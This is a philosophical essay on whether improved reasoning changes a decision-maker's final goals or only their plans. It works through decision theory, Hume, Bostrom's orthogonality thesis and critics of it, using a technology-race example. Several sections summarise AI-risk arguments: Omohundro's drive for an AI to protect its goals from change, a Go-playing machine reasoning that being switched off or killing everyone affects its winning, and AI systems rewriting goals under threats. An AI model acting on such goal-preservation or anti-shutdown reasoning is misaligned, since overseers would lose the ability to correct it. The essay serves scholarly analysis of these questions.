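# Whether Better Reasoning Changes Decision-Makers' Goals or Only Their Means

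## The difference between changing a goal and changing a plan

People whose reasoning improves often act differently afterwards. Some have found a better way to get what they already wanted, and others now want something else. The two changes look alike from outside, but they lead to different predictions about what the person will do next. Someone who has changed only their plan will return to the old one once circumstances change back, while someone with a new goal will look for new ways to reach it.

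If an AI system does whatever its user orders, the distinction matters for whether better reasoning by the user would make those orders safer. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online essay, argues that the first AI systems with general, human-level ability will probably take orders, partly because instruction-following looks easier to build than good values, and partly because the people in charge of such projects like power and prefer their own values to everybody else's. These people might see how dangerous it is for many rival groups to hold such systems and cooperate to stop the spread, or the most selfish of them might attack first. Cooperation requires leaders to understand their situation, but leaders who understand it perfectly well could still attack. The same question arises for proposals to give powerful people AI advisers, which would inform or question them but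 leave the decisions to them.

### Goals and kinds of better reasoning

A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something she wants because it helps bring about something else. A minister may want a larger research budget in order to win a technology race, want to win the race in order to keep the country safe, and want the country safe for no further reason. Only the country's safety is a final goal for her, though a different minister might want to win for the sake of winning.

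"Better reasoning" covers at least three improvements. A person may form more accurate beliefs, draw sounder inferences from the beliefs she has, or reflect more carefully on her goals and her reasons for having them. Much of the disagreement about whether intelligence improves goals depends on which of these a writer has in mind. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which includes accurate beliefs and sound inference but not reflection on goals.

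Reflection is also the hardest of the three to classify. Bostrom says that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Someone who thinks hard and concludes that she never cared much about winning may have changed her goal or discovered what it already was.

### Beliefs and goals in one formula

Decision theorists write the two ingredients of a choice separately. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

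$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here $a$ is an act, such as racing or signing an agreement. Each $s$ is a way the world might be that the agent does not control, $P(s)$ is the probability she gives it, and $u(a,s)$ is the value she puts on what happens if she does $a$ and the world is $s$. According to this theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest total. On the standard interpretation, $P$ represents her beliefs and $u$ her desires (*Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). The desires need not be selfish. The same encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who would rather donate to charity than spend the money on lavish dinners. The theory applies equally to her and to someone who prefers the dinners.

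When the agent learns some evidence $e$, she replaces $P(s)$ with $P(s \mid e)$, her probability for $s$ given $e$. Philosophers call this conditionalising. Her utilities don't change, because $u(a,s)$ is already the value of an outcome if it happens, and evidence about whether it will happen doesn't bear on that value.

This only works if the description of each outcome includes everything the person cares about. A weather report seems to change the value of drinking lemonade this weekend, but if the outcome is described as drinking lemonade in hot weather, the report changes only its probability. Similarly, the minister wants to win the race for the sake of national safety. If a briefing persuades her that victory would provoke a war, she will stop wanting to win, but her final goal will not have changed. So when a leader says she no longer wants something, an observer learns little about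 her final goals without knowing why she wanted it.

### A technology race

Suppose a leader can either race a rival to a powerful technology or sign an agreement to develop it slowly. She values winning at 100, the agreement at 60 and catastrophe at 0, each for its own sake. For simplicity, assume that racing can end only in victory or catastrophe, and that the agreement is safe and holds. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at $p$, racing is worth $100(1-p)$ to her, so she races as long as $p$ is below 40%.

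At an estimate of 10%, racing is worth 90 to her and signing is worth 60, so she races. A forecast then raises her estimate to 50%, which lowers the value of racing to 50, so she signs. Her plan has changed, but she still values the outcomes at 100, 60 and 0.

Better reasoning can have the same effect without new information. Suppose she already believed that each year of a five-year race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, but had carelessly taken 10% as the risk of the whole race. The chance of getting through all five years is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. Her own beliefs therefore imply a risk of about 41%, which is just over the threshold, so she ought to sign.

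Now suppose her estimate is 30%. Racing is worth 70, so she races, and checking her arithmetic will not change that. If she came to care more about the other people a catastrophe would kill, and so raised the value she gives the agreement from 60 to 80, her threshold would fall to 20% and she would sign at the same 30% estimate. She would still rank winning first, the agreement second and catastrophe last, so a questionnaire that asked her to put the three outcomes in order would miss the change.

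In this theory, the 40% and the 20% measure how much she values the agreement, not how cautious she is. Decision theorists assign utilities in the same way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. This places Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the traveller's scale. By the same reasoning, the leader who is indifferent between racing and the agreement at a 40% risk of catastrophe places the agreement 60% of the way from catastrophe to victory. A leader who wants dominance and places the agreement only 20% of the way up will race until the risk passes 80%.

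### What information is worth, and to whom

All three leaders have reason to want the forecast, or at least no reason to refuse it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and finds earlier versions of the idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. The core of it is one inequality. Let $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ be the possible findings. Then

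$$\sum_{k} P(e_k)\,\max_{a} EU(a \mid e_k) \;\geq\; \max_{a} \sum_{k} P(e_k)\,EU(a \mid e_k)$$

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best act for each finding. On the right, she picks one act without looking. Looking cannot leave her worse off in expectation, because she could still pick that same act whatever she found. It leaves her better off in expectation unless a single act would be best for every finding.

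Ahmed and Salow lay out the proof's assumptions in *Don't Look Now*. Gathering the information must take no money or time and must not mean missing other opportunities. It must also not affect the events that determine whether the agent's acts succeed. The agent must maximise expected utility and update by conditionalising. Even then, the gain is only what she should expect given her prior beliefs, since information can always turn out to be misleading.

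Real decisions don't always meet these assumptions. If a leader commissions a risk study and her rival finds out and speeds up, the study has changed the race. Forecasts seldom make anything certain, but *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to evidence that only shifts probabilities. A harder problem is that many people have no single number in mind for a risk like this one, and *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires. Ahmed and Salow also give counterexamples with precise beliefs. In one, a person glances at an unmarked clock face and cannot tell neighbouring positions apart. If the hand is on an odd number, two of the three positions she considers possible are even, so if she bets on odd or even after looking, she chooses even and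 loses. The example depends on a disputed view of what she learns from a glance, but it shows that the theorem is less obvious than it sounds.

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees a gain only by the agent's own standards. Suppose each leader starts with an estimate of 30% and can get a free, accurate forecast that is equally likely to be 10% or 50%.

| Value of the agreement | Races while risk is below | Expected utility without → with forecast | Chance of catastrophe without → with forecast |
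|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (the original leader) | 40% | 70 → 75 | 30% → 5% |
| 80 (more concern for others) | 20% | 80 → 85 | 0% → 5% |
| 20 (wants dominance) | 80% | 70 → 70 | 30% → 30% |

Without the forecast, the original leader would have raced; with it, she races only if the news is good. The leader who wants dominance races either way, so the forecast helps neither her nor anyone else. The leader in the middle row would have signed without the forecast, but now has an even chance of learning that the risk is low enough to gamble on. She is better off in expectation, but the world is exposed to a danger it would have avoided if she hadn't seen the forecast. The numbers are invented, and others would give different results, but the example is enough to rule out a general rule that better-informed leaders give safer orders.

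### Why conduct does not settle the matter

Suppose an observer sees a leader give up racing and sign an agreement. The leader may have raised her estimate of the risk from 30% to 50%, or she may have kept it at 30% and come to value the agreement at 80. The observer cannot tell which happened from this one choice, and might not be able to tell even from seeing all her choices.

Economists call this the identification problem. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, explains it with the case of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think his chance of recovery is 90%. But she may value money more if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. If it is worth twice as much to her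 in that case, her indifference implies a chance of about 82%. In general, an analyst can attribute different probabilities to an agent, rescale her utilities in each state of the world to compensate, and get identical choices.

The same trick works on the race. One leader thinks the risk of catastrophe is 50% and has the original values of 100 for winning, 60 for the agreement and 0 for catastrophe. Another thinks the risk is 30% and also values catastrophe at 0, but her other values depend on whether racing would have been safe. If it would have been, she values winning at about 71 and the agreement at about 43. If it would have ended in catastrophe, she values the agreement at 100. For both leaders, the expected value is 50 for racing and 60 for signing, and they would also agree on any other gamble over these two possibilities. They make the same choices even though the first is more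 afraid of a catastrophe and the second cares more about having prevented one. Leonard Savage, who built the standard version of the theory, admitted in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

All this assumes agents who reason perfectly, which leaders do not. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that different combinations of goals and planning methods can explain the same behaviour, and that preferring the simpler explanation is not enough to identify the right one. The observer also needs assumptions, not drawn from the behaviour itself, about what people want or how they go wrong. A leader who changes course may therefore have learned something, corrected a mistake in her thinking, or changed her goal, and her record of decisions alone may fit all three explanations.

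### Three tests for a change of goal

Better evidence comes from arranging, or waiting for, situations in which the rival explanations predict different conduct.

One test is whether the change lasts when it no longer serves the old goal. A leader who signed because a forecast frightened her should go back to racing when a better forecast reassures her. But the test works only when the risk is between 20% and 40%, where the old and new goals lead to different choices. If the risk falls to 10%, the leader who values the agreement at 80 will race too, because 10% is below her threshold of 20%, and an observer might wrongly conclude that her concern for others was never real.

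Another test is whether the change lasts when nobody is watching. Restraint earns a leader trust from allies and votes at home, so she may practise it in public while keeping a secret programme going. Her conduct when she believes nobody will ever find out is better evidence, but it still does not show why her goal changed. Bostrom points out that an agent might make honouring its commitments a final goal so that others can rely on it. A leader who had done that would keep her word even in secret and would pass the test, even though her reason for adopting the goal was instrumental.

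The remaining test holds beliefs constant, and experimenters could adapt an existing method to run it. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers measure what people believe, randomly assign them different information (such as an optimistic or a pessimistic recession forecast), and measure their beliefs again. For studies of behaviour, *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) traces a chain from the assigned group to the information shown, then to beliefs, and then to behaviour. A study of goals could instead give both groups the same forecast and have one group also spend an hour reflecting on what they want. If the two groups then gave the same estimate of the risk but made different choices, a change of goal would become the leading explanation.

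The researchers would have to measure every belief that bears on the choice, including beliefs about whether the rival will keep the agreement, which an hour of reflection could easily shift. They would also have to measure beliefs by some means other than the choice itself, which the identification problem has already made ambiguous. The simplest way is to ask people what they believe. Another, which Tsakas proposes, is to offer them bets on a side question in which they have no stake. The wife, for instance, could bet on whether her husband had received a trial drug or a placebo, which makes no difference to her once she knows whether he has recovered. Since the drug affects his chances, an analyst can infer from her bets what she believes about his recovery.

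## The view that reasoning serves goals and does not set them

Some philosophers would expect an hour of reflection to leave people's final goals unchanged, unless it also changed their beliefs or calmed them down. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a desire.

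Hume thought we use reasoning to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to learn from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts to find out what sum will pay his debts, and he would have no use for the total if he didn't care about paying them. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to someone who is indifferent to both. He thought desires come from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and that reasoning only directs them towards whatever will bring the pleasure or prevent the pain.

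Hume inferred that reason can't restrain a desire, because only an opposing impulse could do that and reason produces none of its own. He also argued that desires, which he called passions, can't conflict with the truth because, unlike beliefs, they don't represent the world. In this respect, having a desire is like being thirsty or over five feet tall. He therefore made the notorious claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

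Reasoning can still remove many desires that rest on mistakes. Someone may want a fruit because she wrongly thinks it delicious, or want to take a step that won't get her what she wants, and in both cases the desire disappears once she sees the mistake. In the utility formula, reasoning can correct the probabilities and the list of each act's possible outcomes, but the final values come from somewhere else. The leader who wants dominance and races until the risk of catastrophe passes 80% makes no error by Hume's standard if her forecast is accurate.

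Hume could also explain why people often feel that reason has overcome their desires. Some desires, such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. A leader who waits a day after an insult and decides not to retaliate may believe that reason overcame her anger, when on Hume's account her concern for her country outlasted it. So even if Hume is right, time to think could make a leader less dangerous to others by changing which of her existing desires she acts on.

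Hume's argument depends on his short list of what reason does. A philosopher who thinks that reason can also recognise some things as worth wanting will say that it can motivate people by itself, and Hume's remark that desires represent nothing is unlikely to persuade her.

### From Hume to the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis resembles Hume's view but covers every possible mind. It holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any goal. The exceptions include very simple minds, which could not hold very complicated goals, and agents with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. On this view, a superintelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and nobody could assume that it would acquire benevolence, humility or the other values that people associate with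 wisdom.

The thesis is easier to defend because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only instrumental reasoning. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the thesis requires only that the man could still be a superb planner.

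*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing intelligence as accepting a goal and optimising within it, and wisdom as asking whether the goal deserves the effort. It notes that orthogonality would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. But giving two abilities different names does not show that people acquire them separately. Training that made an official better at forecasting might also make her more likely to ask what the forecasts were for.

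A more direct challenge is that some beliefs might motivate by themselves. Perhaps nobody can fully understand that cruelty is wrong without being moved to avoid it. If more intelligent agents also understand more, intelligence would then rule out some goals. Hume's theory blocks this objection, but Bostrom doesn't want to rely on it, so he offers three other ways the thesis could survive. The agent might have desires strong enough to override the motivating belief, it might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring the belief, or its design might be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

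The philosopher John Danaher assessed these replies in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 9*, a 2014 post for an online reading group. He expected a committed moral realist (someone who thinks there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants) to reject the appeal to overriding desires, because for her the moral beliefs would override the desires. He found it harder to answer the suggestion that intelligence might not bring those moral beliefs. An agent can be excellent at getting what it wants without having true beliefs about everything, much as evolution might favour a false belief that helps an animal survive. He said little about the alien design. He concluded that the matter was uncertain and that, given the danger, people should proceed as if the thesis were true.

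For human leaders, the overriding desire is the most familiar of the three. A leader may sincerely believe that racing is wrong and feel some reluctance because of it, but race anyway because her desire to win is stronger.

### What is possible and what is likely

The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent agent could have a goal as strange as counting grains of sand. The strong form adds that there is no special difficulty in building such an agent, however bizarre its goal. Neither form implies that such agents are likely to arise, or as likely as agents with other goals, or that their goals would last. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the usual thought experiments establish only that logic and physics permit almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation. It calls this a very weak thesis with a badly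 chosen name, because "orthogonal" suggests to many readers that the two are statistically unrelated. Bostrom himself notes that the thesis doesn't make it easy to give a machine whatever goal its designers choose.

Careful users of the thesis make a modest claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes it to mean roughly that being very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that a system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. That is enough to make complacency about powerful AI unwise, but reasoning ability could still be correlated with certain goals, just as height is correlated with success at basketball without guaranteeing it.

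Efficiency is one reason to expect reasoning and goals to be correlated. *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that an agent with a particular purpose can ignore features of its environment that don't bear on that purpose and exploit patterns in the problems it does face. A mind equally ready to serve any goal would lose these advantages. On this argument, full orthogonality is possible, but few real systems would have it because it trades away too much efficiency for generality.

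### Why an agent would protect its goals

A separate argument supports the claim that goals are stable. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expects any sufficiently advanced AI system to have a drive to keep its goals from changing, unless its designers counteract it. Bostrom gives the reasoning. Whether an agent gets the future it wants depends partly on what it does later, which depends on the goals it has then. If those goals change, it will probably do less to bring about what it wants now, so it has a reason now to prevent the change.

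Let $u_1$ be the agent's present utility function and $u_2$ a possible replacement, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the acts with the highest expected value under each. Then

$$EU_{u_1}(a_1) \;\geq\; EU_{u_1}(a_2)$$

This is true by definition, since $a_1$ is whichever act scores best on $u_1$. The important choice is to use $u_1$ on both sides. The agent has not changed yet, so it can judge the change only by its present goal.

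The original leader in the technology race values victory at 100, the agreement at 60 and catastrophe at 0, and puts the risk of racing at 30%. Her adviser suggests a retreat where she would think about the people a catastrophe would kill. She expects to come back valuing the agreement at 80, and therefore to sign it. By her present values, signing is worth 60 and racing is worth 70, so going on the retreat would lower her expected value by 10. She would accept a free forecast from the same adviser, because it would help her act on the values she already has. Good's theorem about free information gives her no reason to accept an experience that would replace those values.

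The reason is weaker than it may look. Her old and new values lead to different choices only when the risk is between 20% and 40%, so outside that range she would lose nothing from the retreat. The argument also applies only to final goals. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to change their instrumental goals routinely as they learn. Finally, the inequality compares what the agent would do with each goal, assuming everyone else behaves the same. Others may behave differently if they can see what the agent wants.

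### When changing a goal pays

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes cases where other people's reactions make a new goal worth having. In one, an AI system promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Suppose her help adds 10 to the system's utility and giving the reward subtracts 3. Once she has helped, the system does better by withholding the reward, so she doesn't believe the promise or help, and the system gains nothing. If it could visibly rewrite its utility function so that breaking the promise would subtract 5, she would help, and the system would gain 7 even by its original utility function.

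Bargaining works in a similar way. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly couldn't stand receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, though two such agents would get nothing. An AI system might also make itself hate giving in to threats, so that nobody would bother to blackmail it.

These changes carry risks that an agent would have to foresee. Miller and colleagues imagine a system that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both adopt a goal that gives half the weight to each. They then meet a powerful third system that wants thumbtacks and no paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because under their shared goal the many extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip. The first system has gone from wanting only paperclips to wanting none in two voluntary steps,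 each of which looked good by the goal it had at the time.

Miller and colleagues expect an AI system that dominates its surroundings to keep its goal, one with a few powerful neighbours to modify it somewhat, and one in a fierce struggle for survival to give up nearly all of it for whatever makes others treat it well. They therefore use their own definitions of "strong" and "weak". Their strong thesis holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, and their weak thesis holds that each combination is possible in some environment. Their examples are thought experiments that count only against their strong thesis, and they require goals that others can observe at least in part.

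Bostrom lists further exceptions. An agent might want to have certain goals, as a compassionate person might want to be moved by compassion, or it might drop part of a complicated goal to save memory. In all these cases, the agent changes its goals because doing so serves the goals it already has. A more intelligent agent will notice more occasions to do this, so someone who accepts Hume's account of motivation can still expect intelligence to affect final goals.

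### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its premises are that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise requires general intelligence, which covers every kind of thinking that people do, while the second, the orthogonality thesis, is true only of instrumental intelligence. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow, and using the same sense in both premises would make at least one of them false. They accept that a purely instrumental system could still do great damage if people design or use it badly.

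One of Müller and Cannon's examples is a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Defenders of the standard argument readily imagine the machine working out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everybody would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also consider whether the goal itself makes sense.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and might sometimes do so, but would need a standard for comparing that goal with others. If a machine that wants paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each leads to, and it will usually keep the one it has. Häggström's exception is a case in which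 a stronger machine offers to maintain a mountain of paperclips if the first one changes its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the first one refuses.

Häggström treats moral claims in the same way. Müller and Cannon suggest that the Go machine might realise that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström replies that negative utility, for this machine, just means winning fewer games. He concludes that the claim is false and that greater intelligence should make the machine less likely to accept it, just as it makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

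The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a machine built to make paperclips couldn't see that ecosystems matter more by some deeper measure, and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. That is a fair answer about an imaginary machine, whose goal is stipulated. But if every change of heart in a person also proves that their real goal was something else all along, then no observation could count against the view that reasoning leaves final goals alone.

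### The appeal to moral facts

Häggström concedes that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular because it assumes a mind can have a fixed final goal of that kind. It also assumes that "better" can only mean better for the agent's own goal, which moral realists deny. If the wrongness of killing everybody is a fact like any other, a very intelligent agent might discover it and stop.

Häggström points out that for intelligence to lead agents to moral goals, moral facts would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and knowing them would have to compel it to act. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it but gives it some probability, and accepts that most of his case would fail if it were true. Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could hold even then, because grasping moral facts might take some faculty that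 a brilliant planner can lack. People already seem to differ in this way. A selfish leader could pass an ethics exam and remain selfish, though a realist can reply that she did not fully understand her own answers.

Häggström also describes a middle possibility, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. As an agent reflects, it could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but on only one if the Tall Order is right. There might instead be several goals on which agents settle, each attracting agents that start with similar goals. Reflection would then change what many agents want without leading them all to the same goal.

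### Competition and selection

The most recent challenge, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, does not rely on moral facts. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a superintelligent paperclip-maker is possible and that intelligence doesn't produce human morality, but denies that the goal of making paperclips would last. As the machine's picture of the world improves, it must keep working out what counts as a paperclip in its new concepts, and it must resist changes that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that seek intelligence and power for their own sake have neither problem. The essay predicts that systems that seek more intelligence will win out over time.

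The usual answer is that a paperclip-maker can pursue science and power for as long as they are useful, without valuing them for themselves. The essay replies that this doesn't show the machine's motives would last through long reflection and competition. It gives more weight to the possibility that a machine with a foolish goal wins early and eliminates its rivals. But it argues that even this machine would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it cannot foresee, so the pressure to become more intelligent would continue.

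Several readers objected that the essay argued against the wrong claim. They said the thesis is about which minds a designer could build, and that everybody already agrees that competition favours some goals over others. Another reader doubted that competition favours intelligence, since ants do very well without much of it and vast numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might defeat a few clever ones. A third suggested that holding on to power might be easier than the essay assumes.

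The readers are right that neither form of the thesis specifies which goals would survive competition. But the stability of goals still matters, because many predictions of catastrophe depend on it. The essay's evidence is thin. Its example is that humans, whom evolution shaped to survive and reproduce, now build rockets and ruin their lives over chess. This shows that intelligent creatures can come to have goals very different from those they were shaped to pursue, but not that they tend to start wanting intelligence. Selection can also change which goals are common without changing anybody's mind. If a ruthless party promotes the members who most want power, its leadership will want power more each year, even if no member reflects on their goals. According to the essay, a finding that reflection tends not to unsettle narrow goals would count against its view, and researchers could look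 for this in people.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects to separating intelligence from values. A mind in the real world faces far more possible actions and consequences than it could calculate, and he thinks it can focus on the relevant ones only because it already has values. Language models acquire their values, along with their knowledge, from human writing, so he concludes that the thesis does not apply to them. Even if every intelligence needs a rich set of values, as his argument implies, those values can include cruel ones, and the human writing that models learn from contains plenty of cruelty.

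### Human goals

Neither form of the thesis predicts what happens when a particular person reflects, nor do most of the objections to it. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. An adviser cannot infer anything about a particular official from the possibility that a superintelligence whose goal is to count grains of sand lies elsewhere in that space.

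Goal preservation comes closer, since it would apply to any agent with a definite final goal, but most people don't have one. Häggström says that people lack a clear view of their final goals, if they have any, and often try out one after another until something suits them. He regards this flexibility as confusion rather than intelligence. His nearest human equivalent to the paperclip-maker is a heroin addict who robs his old mother to pay for the next dose. Bostrom observes that people may want to change their goals because the ones they have conflict. People also choose to do things that they know will change their goals. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, knowing that she will come to love it for its own sake.

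Omohundro's account allows for a stage before a system's goals are settled. His talk *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) gives the example of a machine that is supposed to play both chess and checkers and must decide how much weight to give each. He expects it to clarify its goals and write them down as a utility function. Until it does, it has no single function to protect. For a person, a large part of reflection is working out how much one goal matters against another.

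This changes the calculation about the retreat. Suppose the leader still puts the risk at 30% but doesn't know whether she values the agreement at 60 or 80, and thinks each equally likely. Racing is worth 70 to her, and signing is worth 70 on average. If the retreat would let her find out which value is right, she could race if it is 60 and sign if it is 80, for an average of 75. She now has the same reason to go on the retreat as she had to accept the forecast, provided the retreat would reveal a value she already holds rather than create one.

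## The view that reasoning can revise goals

If the leader comes back from her retreat knowing that she values the agreement at 80, she has learned something about herself. Many philosophers think reflection can also give people new final goals and remove existing ones. They describe several ways this might happen, some of which Hume could accept while still holding that reasoning only serves desires.

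### Ends that turn out to be means

As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the American moral philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire intrinsic if it would persist while the person put the desired thing's probable consequences out of mind. Suppose a man has wanted a promotion for years and believes he wants it for its own sake, then realises he wouldn't want it if his father never heard about it. His desire for promotion fails Brandt's test. He wanted his father's approval all along, so reflection has corrected his belief about his final goals without changing them.

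Means can also become ends. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on AI risk, describes someone who drives to the grocery store only to buy groceries. After the hundredth trip, she has grown a little attached to the drive and would miss it if she moved away. Her final goals have changed slightly, through habit rather than reasoning.

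### Vague goals

Some goals are too vague to act on until a person decides what they involve. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) imagines waking up and wanting some exercise. A two-mile run would be the exercise itself, not a means to it in the way a bus is a means of getting to work. He can still reason about whether to run or use his stationary bicycle, which might be easier on his knees but might wake the neighbours.

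The same process can reshape a larger goal. A man who wants to be a good father may at first have little idea what that requires. If he decides that it means being home for supper rather than earning enough for a better school, he will come to want to be home for its own sake.

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves. Aurel Kolnai contradicted him in the title of an essay, *Deliberation Is of Ends*. Wiggins (1980), however, argued in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* that Aristotle's own work allows for deliberation about ends. Aristotle held that choices reveal character better than actions do. Wiggins thinks this makes sense only if choosing includes specifying one's end, so that a self-indulgent man's choices show what he wrongly takes a good life to be.

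A person who makes a vague goal specific needs a way to do so that isn't arbitrary. Henry Richardson's early work *Rational Deliberation of Ends* proposes choosing the version that best fits all of the person's other goals, and Richardson (1994) developed a full theory of how people can reason about their final goals. The father has a good reason to choose the suppers if they also suit his marriage and his dislike of overtime. But what fits best depends on what else a person wants. A minister who wants her country to be safe and also resents a rival may find that the best fit is a kind of safety that requires dominating the rival.

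### Conflicting goals

Reasoning can also show someone that her goals conflict. Suppose a woman has three job offers. She prefers the well-paid job to the one near home, the one near home to the interesting one, and the interesting one to the well-paid one. Whichever she takes, she would rather have another. Reversing any one of these preferences would give her a consistent ranking, but each reversal puts a different job at the top. She can work out that she has to change one of her preferences, but she can't decide which by logic alone.

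In practice, a person deciding what she wants from work would consult other things she cares about, such as her health or her children, and these could change what she wants. An official torn between mercy and loyalty to her party can do the same, and she could become consistent by giving up mercy.

### Choosing something to live for

Schmidtz's main example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to do something with it. She decides to become a surgeon because that would give her a career, and later comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, after Socrates' "midwife" method of teaching, because she achieves it by giving birth to other goals.

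One objection is that surgery is still only a means to having a career. Schmidtz answers by asking what happens when the earlier goal goes away. If Kate had become a surgeon for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to go on. Her goal of settling on a career has also gone away, because she has achieved it, yet she still wants to be a surgeon. She may still value having a career, but she no longer has to pursue one.

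Schmidtz admits that some people go on working only for money or to keep busy. Whether Kate is one of them depends on her psychology, and he sees no reason to assume that she must be. He may have learned to love writing partly because it would help his career, but he thinks he could still want to write after retiring.

Kate could not have made herself love surgery just by deciding to. Schmidtz says that people often grow into their goals through habit, as they do when they come to love someone, and that they start with some goals they never chose, such as survival. He thinks they can later acquire reasons even for goals they did not choose. For example, a person who finds something to live for is more likely to survive, and she also gains a reason to survive, because it lets her pursue what she has found.

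The argument for goal preservation gives Kate little reason to resist such a change, since her new goal fills a gap and need not displace anything she wanted. The same is true of bored or desperate people who find a purpose in medicine or in a war.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Hume allowed that people lose desires that rest on mistakes, such as wanting a fruit that turns out to taste bad. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt claimed that facts can also make people stop wanting things they had wanted for their own sake.

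Brandt's procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, tests a desire by having the person repeatedly bring the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. For example, a woman who grew up poor might be unable to bear seeing her savings fall, although her pension covers all her needs and she isn't saving for anything. The relevant facts might include that she will probably die with most of the money unspent and that she has missed holidays with her grandchildren to keep it. Brandt calls her desire rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational if it would not.

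Brandt strictly limited what may influence the decision-maker. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, lists the permitted information: the accepted science of her day, other facts for which there is publicly available evidence, and the principles of logic. Murphy (1999) points out that this requires less than the full information Henry Sidgwick and Peter Railton demand in similar theories. Brandt excluded evaluative language, rewards, punishments, other people's prestige and artificially induced relaxation. Sennett explains that he wanted to keep out anything that might covertly introduce someone's values.

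Brandt based the procedure on a theory of learning by association, which Adrian Piper discusses in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Children come to like or dislike things that occur with pleasure or distress (contiguity conditioning), and the reaction then spreads to similar things (stimulus generalisation). A girl whose mother wept over an empty purse might grow up to dread any fall in her bank balance. If she repeatedly attended to the differences between her situation and her mother's, she could learn to tell them apart, and the dread would weaken.

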